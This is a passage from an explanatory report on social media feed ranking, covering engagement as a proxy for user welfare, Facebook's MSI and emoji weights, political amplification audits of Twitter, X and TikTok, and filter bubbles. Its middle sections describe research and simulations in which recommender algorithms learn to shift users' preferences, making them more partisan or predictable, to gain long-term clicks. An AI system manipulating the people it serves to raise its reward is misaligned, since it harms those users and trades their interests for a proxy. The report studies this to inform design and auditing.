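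Now suppose the company instead improves its posts, keeping p at 0. The posts hold her genuine interest for longer, so q rises to about 0.93. She again reads 14 items, but her net value is 7 rather than 1. The company can't distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Moreish posts can also be good for her. If posts with more pull are also more enjoyable, so that v equals 1.5 + 0.4p, her net value rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when she reads nearly 19 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her net value only up to the peak, and the company doesn't know where the peak is.

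The model shows that longer use can mean lower welfare even when a company means well, but not how often this happens on real platforms. It also assumes that a feed doesn't change the user's tastes. Its ranking of the two selves is debatable, since a person who plans to spend the evening reading about pensions but watches comedy instead may have made the better choice. Real companies also track whether people return. Because users differ in how much they will put up with, some would leave early and so warn the company of a problem, though it would still have to work out why they left.

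### What Twitter users said about their feeds

A direct test is to ask people about the posts a feed chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and hid the page while it worked. At the same time, the researchers built a chronological feed from the ten newest tweets by accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together. The questions covered the emotions of the tweet's author, the participants' own emotions, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, the questions also covered the author's leaning, any hostility towards opponents, and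 how the tweet made participants feel about each side.

The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
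| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Authors' hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers reported slightly more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since companies keep the versions that bring users back. To check the readers' judgements, they also put the questions about the tweets themselves to GPT-4, a language model, and its answers followed the same pattern.

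The last two rows of the table matter most for the proxy argument. People slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose overall, so the audit doesn't show that users dislike ranked feeds. But the ranking failed with political tweets. The ones it chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people were less inclined to want them. Twitter's own experiments had found that users spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so their behaviour favoured ranking while their answers about political tweets did not.

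That gap may have other causes. People may give survey answers that sound respectable but that they only half mean. The two feeds also differed in whose tweets they showed as well as in how they ordered them, because the chronological feed held only accounts the user followed, while the ranked feed could include strangers. The participants were younger than Twitter's American users as a whole, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in a national survey. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within the hour.

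Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each user's feed from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The pool was small, and engagement ranking had picked half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Still, the result is some evidence that ranking by what users say they want would not meet society's needs.

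In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. They then calculated the correlation between the two, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted from among those posts ran mildly against users' own, at −0.15, and more so for Democrats than for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

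Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values in both parties, but replies hardly did (about 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to confront posts they object to, and that the ranking algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and the personal engagement data they could label came from only 149 people. If they are right, replies are the worst proxy for what people value, even though Twitter's published weights counted a reply far more than a like.

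### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook put friends and family ahead of publishers in its News Feed and gave the feed a new objective, and its own researchers later recorded what happened. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompted lots of discussion. Facebook would keep demoting posts that begged for comments.

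Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. He told users he expected their time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Facebook therefore appeared to be giving up an easy measure for a better one.

Facebook had another motive, which it publicised less. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service. Rachel Metz of CNN Business reported from internal documents that the company drew up the plan quickly in December 2017. The two motives are compatible. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

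Facebook's new measure, MSI, awarded points for interactions. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked weights, gives 15 to 30 points for a comment, depending on its length. Even at 15 points each, the 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post, many of them critical, would count for as much as 240,000 likes before the multipliers.

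The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would. In tests run in August 2018, the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the posts from close connections were also more trustworthy. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

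According to the measurement company Comscore, traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months at BuzzFeed, 12% lower at ABC News and 46% lower at the conservative site Breitbart. Facebook had warned publishers to expect a loss, but these figures include changes in traffic from any cause.

Over the next two years, company researchers expressed more concern in their memos. They found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. They also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned comments. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks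 on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

This is a familiar problem with proxies, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Once people have a reason to raise a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it used to indicate. A long comment thread may have been a fair sign of a good conversation when nobody was trying to make threads long.

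The evidence on how much the change mattered is weaker. Parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in getting its traffic back. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the new ranking existed, so the figure is weak evidence about Facebook's effect. Many of the critical memos came from staff whose job was to look for problems. Their reports are good evidence of what Facebook knew and of what some publishers and parties believed the feed rewarded, but poorer evidence of how much anger the feed would have contained without the change.

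### The angry emoji

Facebook's weights on emoji reactions later attracted the most publicity. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so suggested a stronger response to the post. One employee warned that the weights could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The Post also reported, in a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

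Other writers joined Techdirt in criticising the Post. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it about 25 times as often, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook singled out anger for promotion, but it doesn't make the weight harmless, because a publisher deciding what to post could still get five times as much ranking credit from an angry reaction as from a like, however often people clicked "love" on other posts.

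By September 2020, Facebook's reactions were worth between zero and two points. Facebook had cut the angry reaction to zero, and this had no effect on engagement, according to a note on the Post's report, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If so, Facebook could have made that change years earlier without losing engagement.

### What Facebook changed, and what it said

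Other fixes seemed likely to reduce engagement more. Facebook's staff traced part of the problem to a component called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a wider change that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she reported him as saying that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This meant that a change intended to protect users could be rejected for lowering MSI, a measure Facebook had introduced to represent their wellbeing.

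In August 2021, the month before the Journal published its report, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied the internal documents, testified to the US Congress on October 5, 2021. Zuckerberg responded in a post that evening (McGregor, 2021, *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does*). He called the claim that Facebook pushed anger for profit "deeply illogical" because, he said, advertisers don't want to appear beside angry content (Entrepreneur). He also asked why a company that put profit first would have made a change it knew would reduce the time people spent on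 Facebook (GoLocalProv, *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*).

The argument about time has some force, because the documents confirm that time spent fell. But they also show that the company was worried about comments and daily users, and both improved. The point about advertisers concerns what Facebook intended, while its researchers were complaining about what the formula rewarded. Their complaint could be right even if nobody wanted people to be angry.

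In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, a Facebook vice president, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He wrote that some ideas from research have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a company may reasonably reject them. That is true of any organisation, and outsiders who had seen only some of the documents couldn't easily judge the balance. But he didn't say what had outweighed the benefits of Stepanov's proposal, and she named in her memo the measure that Zuckerberg was protecting.

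Facebook also told 60 Minutes that polarization in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had grown (CBS News, *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*). This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Facebook divided America. But the claim in the memos was narrower, that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material, and national trends in polarization can't show whether it did.

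### Why companies keep using it

Engagement is still hard to replace. Like Google's click data, it accumulates without anyone having to ask for it. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences are much scarcer than engagement data and so harder to predict.

People's answers may also be less honest than their choices. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements because answers can predict behaviour poorly, and people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Overruling someone's behaviour also means deciding which of their choices don't count. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some guests have the same trouble with nuts as others have with crisps, and they don't think the host should ban crisps.

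Engagement often tracks what people like. Across all tweets, people rated Twitter's ranked feed slightly higher than the chronological one, and on X, people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. The problems in these studies were mainly with political posts and replies. A company could still use engagement but change which actions it counts, and for which subjects. Facebook eventually did some of this for politics.

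Companies already combine engagement with other signals. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer a survey question about a post and use the prediction in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can keep more users coming back. Engagement still dominates the ranking, partly because a company that sells advertising has little reason to prefer a shorter visit, even if its users would rate that visit more highly.

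## Could a feed learn to change its users?

Kleinberg and colleagues model how well a feed serves the preferences a user already has, and they treat those preferences as fixed. The party guest in their example likes crisps just as much after emptying the bowl as before. But what people read and watch also affects what they like. A feed might therefore shape preferences as well as serve them, and a user who is content with her feed might be content partly because of what it has shown her.

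### Russell's argument

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm can gain clicks by changing people. One might expect an algorithm built to maximise clicks to show each user what she likes. Russell wrote that the real solution is to change her preferences so that her clicks become more predictable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

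1. The system's objective is to collect as many clicks as possible over time.
2. The items it shows a user affect what she will click on later.
3. Predictable users yield more clicks, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
4. A capable learning algorithm will find whatever course of action yields the most clicks, including courses its designers never considered.
5. Therefore such a system will tend to show items that make users more predictable, and perhaps more extreme.

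A feed could learn to change its users without anyone at the company intending it. According to the New Statesman (2021), Russell said in his BBC Reith Lectures that designers had expected their algorithms to show people more of what they already liked.

Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that if you nudge somebody hundreds of times a day, "you can move them a long way". That is plausible, but friends, work and other media also nudge people, and not always in the same direction. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, and any gain from it might be negligible compared with the much easier gain from matching their current tastes. The discussion also distinguishes changing what people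 want from giving them new information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch twenty of its videos because she would always have liked them.

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* places Russell's case in a broader class, where a program's reward depends on what a person does. Such a program can earn its reward by offering something the person values, exploiting a mental shortcut such as yielding to social pressure, deceiving her with clickbait, or making her watch an advertisement before she can continue. All of these can work without changing her tastes. The paper treats addiction and changes in belief as second-order effects that may build up through repeated feedback.

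*Human Compatible* also lists consequences, including the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, but the five steps above don't establish any of them. *Book Review*, a 2020 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, cited studies that found no tendency for social media to increase support for right-wing populism, though it added that Russell seemed aware of most such objections. Russell's argument concerns what an algorithm could gain by changing political attitudes, so experiments on attitudes are needed to show whether feeds have changed them.

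### The next click and the next twenty

In the formal version, the user is part of the environment that the system acts on. Let u stand for her preferences and a for the item the system shows. Her preferences at the next step depend on both:

u(t+1) = f(u(t), a(t))

The system chooses items to maximise

r(u(1), a(1)) + γ · r(u(2), a(2)) + γ² · r(u(3), a(3)) + …

where r is the expected reward, such as the chance of a click, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next click matters. Such a system is called myopic, and it gains nothing from changing u, because the benefit would arrive too late to count. If γ is close to 1, an item that loses a click now can pay for itself by raising later click rates. Finding good choices in this setting is the job of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

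Suppose a user clicks on 30% of general news and 20% of partisan commentary. Suppose also that each partisan item she sees raises her click rate on the next one by five percentage points, up to 60%. The table gives the expected clicks from showing her only one kind of item.

| Items shown | General news only | Partisan commentary only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
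| 20 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

A system that maximises the next click shows general news every time. A system that maximises total clicks over more than five items shows partisan commentary from the start. By the ninth item, the user clicks on the commentary twice as often as she ever clicked on general news.

The program doesn't need a record of her opinions for this to work. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The program's rewards therefore depend on interests it never observes, and if its recommendations affect those interests, it can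 increase its rewards by changing them.

### Simulated users

Researchers have tested the argument mainly on simulated people, which requires a rule for how preferences change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) says researchers can either take this rule from psychology or models of how opinions spread, or learn it from data.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether making a system myopic, so that it learns only from its current reward, is enough to prevent the problem. They say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a program's measured performance, and call it hidden when the program would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now and earns it a full point in the next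 round. A myopic program should always defect, and ordinary ones did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better and were duplicated, so cooperation often spread even though each copy still learned only from its current reward. Even without population-based training, a simple learning program set to ignore the future kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because its present and past actions tended to be the same.

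Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. They programmed its simulated users to become more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and groups of users to use the service more when they liked what they saw there. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit these effects. Moving copies of the system between different groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the cooperation test but did not work well for the news recommender.

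Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender influences users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Their program recommended 30 posts to every simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. This assumption has some basis in research on Twitter users, but they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified.

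The program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist posts to the centrist, whom opposing posts could not polarise.

A crude alternative that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per post earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. The result might also mean that tampering adds little reward, and noise could hide the difference on a real platform. The comparison is inconclusive because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing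 side and so polarise a partisan user by accident.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared a planning system with a myopic one on simulated users. These users drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and some preferences made their choices less random and so easier to serve. The planning system earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the myopic one, and concentrated users in one region of the range of possible preferences. The researchers also scored the items users chose by the preferences those users had started with. The myopic system then scored 1.99 and the planning system −0.08, which means that the planning system's users were highly engaged with items that would have had no appeal for them at the start.

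Carroll and colleagues also trained a planning system with an objective that gave credit for satisfying users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. Its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, but engagement fell by about 30% to 5.28, below that of the myopic system. They call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company paid by the click.

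In this work, all the evidence that an algorithm can learn to change people to get more clicks later comes from simulations. In each one, the researchers wrote the rule for how content changes people, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to change them. The simulations show that an algorithm can learn to do this if the researchers' assumptions hold, but they can't show how strongly real posts change real tastes or whether people with extreme views are easier to predict.

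### How far ahead do real feeds plan?

The formula that X published has no term for how a post might change a user's reactions next month, so X's ranking appears to be myopic in the relevant sense.

Other companies have gone further. Carroll and colleagues report a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, with notable work from YouTube and Meta and significant performance gains. The forum discussion of Russell's claim cites a paper in which Facebook used deep reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. According to that discussion, the paper leaves unclear whether a myopic method would have done as well. A system that plans over an evening's session also does not necessarily plan over the months it might take to change someone's politics.

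Krueger and colleagues' result suggests that a feed could also learn to change its users through the experiments that engineers use to set its weights. If one version happened to make its users more habitual or more partisan, and those users came back more, engineers who judged versions by return visits would keep it, even though the model inside predicted only the next reaction. The company's testing would then correspond to the outer layer in the simulation. This is an analogy rather than a finding, and choosing between a few versions is a much weaker search than repeatedly copying the best of twenty programs.

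### Drift without planning

A feed could change its users even without an incentive to do so. In the example above, suppose the user starts by clicking on 32% of the partisan commentary she sees instead of 20%. Partisan commentary is now more likely than general news to get the next click, so the myopic system shows it, her click rate rises, and the system shows it again. Her click rate ends up at the same 60% ceiling, even though changing her did not count toward the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues' myopic system also changed users in this way, though less than their planning system did.

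Even a fixed selection might change users' tastes. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate 50 film viewers and recommended them only action and horror. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated viewers tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. The result may reflect the language models more than real film audiences, since the models' training data presumably includes a good deal of writing about how familiarity breeds liking.

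A company could remove all long-term planning from its feed and still find its users' tastes narrowing. Changing the system's incentives addresses Russell's mechanism, but someone has to measure accidental drift.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

The best evidence from real users comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a spring 2022 experiment there. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

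The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign week, late-night use in the first group *rose* by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped boosting the videos.

According to Luo and colleagues, the ranking algorithm had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and, because it rarely showed them any, had little data to correct the error. The reminders produced new data, the algorithm updated its estimates, and it went on to recommend more celebrity content. The platform's staff, not an algorithm, chose the boost, and their official aim was to reduce late-night use.

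The effect is surprisingly large for at most one boosted video per person, and the study needs to be repeated elsewhere. The explanation is also hard to confirm. Luo and colleagues cite changes in the mix of videos that users received, and differences between users, as evidence that the algorithm adapted and that persuasion or novelty alone can't explain the result. But if the reminders had given people a *new* interest in celebrities, the algorithm would have adapted to that in much the same way.

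Other experiments with real users have the same limitation. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which gave 95% of customers its own recommendations and the other 5% a selection based on popularity. Wayfair's recommendations led people to search and click more and made them more likely to buy. This doesn't show that customers' tastes changed, because the recommendations may have helped them find furniture that suited the tastes they already had.

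### Discovered tastes and changed tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing for tampering by training the same system in a world where its recommendations have no effect on users' preferences. If it learns to recommend different things there, the original system was exploiting its influence. Researchers can run this test only in simulation, because they can't switch off that influence in real people.

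Carroll and colleagues' comparison with a random feed is easier to imagine on a real platform, but a random feed also influences people, and not every departure from it is manipulation. As Krueger and colleagues point out, people change their minds because of good arguments and new evidence. A feed that held everyone to their old tastes would poorly serve someone who had become interested in politics on her own.

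A field experiment could help show whether a feed changes its users. A platform could randomly assign users to two ranking algorithms for some months, then show both groups the same posts for a while. The groups should click at similar rates if the algorithms had only learned users' tastes, and at different rates if the users had changed. But a user who had discovered a channel she always would have liked might look the same as one whose tastes had shifted, so the researchers would also have to ask people what they knew of before and what they care about now. Testing Russell's mechanism would also require one algorithm to plan ahead and the other to predict only the next click.

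## What do feed algorithms show more and less of?

A feed can show some kinds of post more than others without changing anyone's tastes or opinions. An item's amplification is the extra exposure it gets from a ranking. This can only be measured by comparison with another feed, so researchers have to decide which feed to use.

### More than what?

Suppose 20 of the first 100 posts in a user's ranked feed are about politics. Her chronological feed would have had 15, so the ranking has amplified politics by a third compared with that feed. But over the whole day, 25 of every 100 posts by the accounts she follows were political, many of them posted hours before she looked. Compared with everything she could have seen from those accounts, the ranking has cut politics by a fifth. A researcher sets up a test account that follows the same people but never clicks on anything, and it also gets 20 political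 posts. This suggests her clicks are not the reason for the amplification.

All three comparisons are correct, but none of the baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, news outlets were much more prominent in the chronological feeds than in the ranked ones. One could say the ranking demoted news organisations, or that it stopped them filling the feed by posting all day.

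A chronological baseline also leaves out much of a modern feed, because it contains only posts from accounts the user follows. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports that about half the posts in X's "For You" feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, up from 37% in 2023. For the two test accounts in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), 20% of posts came from accounts they followed. Researchers usually have to compare simulated users with each other to study posts from accounts users don't follow.

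### Politicians on Twitter in 2020

The largest audit with a chronological baseline comes from inside Twitter. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

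An amplification of 0% means that users of both feeds were equally likely to see a party's tweets, and 100% means that users of the ranked feed were twice as likely to see them. Every major party gained from ranking, but in six of the seven countries the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

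When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification, although their result for whole parties is often taken to mean that the algorithm preferred right-wing politicians. The two findings can both be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In the chronological feed, each politician reaches 10 of 100 users, and party colleagues reach the same 10. In the ranked feed, each politician reaches 20, an amplification of 100%. If the two left-wing politicians still reach the same people as each other, their party's amplification is also 100%. If the two right-wing politicians now have only 10 people in common, they reach 30 between them, and their party's amplification is 200%. Twitter's ranking may therefore have shown the right's tweets to more people without favouring its politicians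 individually.

Huszár and colleagues also found that, among tweets linking to American news articles, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones and right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones, though the details depended on which of two media-bias ratings they used. They found no sign that ranking favoured extreme parties, as those on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

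The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had shared. It also can't explain the lean to the right, though Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. The audit describes a system whose owner, name and ranking model have since changed.

### X around the 2024 US election

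Newer audits have had to work without the company's help. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X from election day, November 5, to November 28, 2024. A language model controlled each account, playing one of 14 characters based on census data and a survey of political types. It read posts and decided whether to like them, follow the accounts that posted them, open the replies or move on. Each account divided its time between the For You feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

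The table converts the main results into posts per hundred.

| Kind of post | Following feed | For You feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0 | 43.4 | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9 | 18.4 | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5 | 6.1 | −6.1% (not statistically clear) |
| Polarizing | 14.0 | 18.5 | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9 | 5.4 | +39.2% |

Toxic posts were amplified the most but accounted for only one or two extra posts in a hundred. The political lean is more striking because the For You feed increased right-leaning posts by similar amounts for left-leaning characters (22.3%) and right-leaning ones (24.5%). It cut left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning characters, with no clear change for left-leaning ones. A 2023 field experiment with real X users also found more conservative posts in the ranked feed.

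Ye and colleagues audited X in the same season and reached a seemingly different conclusion. They ran 120 test accounts that never liked or clicked on anything. Some followed left-wing politicians and news outlets, some right-wing ones, some both and some neither. Among posts from accounts they didn't follow, the left-leaning test accounts saw more left-wing voices than those that followed both sides, and the right-leaning test accounts saw more right-wing voices.

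The different baselines can explain much of the disagreement. Morosini and colleagues compared each user's ranked feed with her Following feed, which for a left-leaning user may already be full of left-wing posts. Ye and colleagues compared left-leaning users with balanced users, who follow both sides. A left-leaning user's ranked feed could therefore show more left-wing posts than a balanced user's, but no more than her own Following feed.

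The two audits' results are closer for users X has little data on. Ye and colleagues' 30 neutral accounts followed nobody. Among the 100 accounts that X showed them most, right-leaning ones received 31% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 21%. Balanced accounts, however, got a roughly even mix.

Neither audit shows that X meant to favour the right. Much of the data comes from the weeks around Donald Trump's victory, when his supporters may have been posting more and drawing more replies. Morosini and colleagues published in 2026, but their results cover the 2024 feed, before X moved to the Grok-based model described in its current code. The German audit covered January 2025 and compared how often each party's members appeared in the feed with how often they posted. It found the feed politically unrepresentative, but it used two test accounts, which are too few to show much about a whole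 country.

### TikTok without a chronological feed

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so the accounts a user follows are a poor baseline. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) instead compared Democratic accounts with matching Republican ones. Each week from April to November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party on the first day, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced usable data.

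*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of that material attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans.

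The researchers also tested whether the feed leaned Republican because Republican videos were more popular. They worked out what 48 versions of the feed would have contained if videos had been chosen in proportion to their likes, comments, shares, followers and other public measures. None leaned as strongly Republican as the real feed, and most leaned Democratic.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but TikTok also has data that outsiders lack on how long people watch each video and when they swipe away. The training videos weren't a perfect match either. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the Republican channels were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders. The researchers don't claim to know whether TikTok intended the lean, and their accounts captured only a user's first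 week. An earlier audit by the same team found that YouTube's American recommendations leaned left, so the lean to the right isn't common to all recommenders.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked the hourly reach of 2,753 videos on three contested topics from 67 political accounts. It found no evidence that TikTok was moderately or severely suppressing one side. This doesn't contradict the election audit, because two videos can get the same total views while one reaches mostly its own supporters and the other reaches a mixed audience.

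### The filter bubble

In his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser described how conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He had been clicking more often on his liberal friends' links, and Facebook had filtered his feed accordingly. Pariser predicted that personalization would show people mostly information that suited their existing views, and that they wouldn't notice because they hadn't chosen the filter and couldn't see what it removed.

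People also sort themselves by making friends with people like them, following outlets they agree with and skipping articles they expect to dislike. Pariser's claim therefore requires evidence that ranking adds to this sorting.

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, tried to separate these influences using six months of data on 10.1 million American users. They measured how much news was cross-cutting, meaning shared mainly by people on the other side of politics. If liberals had received news from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting. The share was 24% among stories their friends posted and about 22% after Facebook ranked those stories. Overall, the researchers concluded that people's own choices limited exposure to opposing views more than ranking did.

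All three researchers worked for Facebook, and critics interpreted their figures differently. Ranking made liberals about 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story, and their own clicking habits reduced their exposure by a further 6%, so the algorithm mattered slightly more than clicking for them. For conservatives, the figures were 5% and 17%. The sample included only people who stated their politics on their profiles, a small and probably unusual minority. Critics such as Zeynep Tufekci also objected to comparing the algorithm's effect with that of individual choice, because the algorithm learns from people's choices and then limits their later ones. Users' friendships are not entirely their own choice either, because Facebook suggests whom to befriend.

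I find no way around Tufekci's objection in data of this kind.

 Records of ordinary use can't separate a user's choices from a ranking that has already learned from them.

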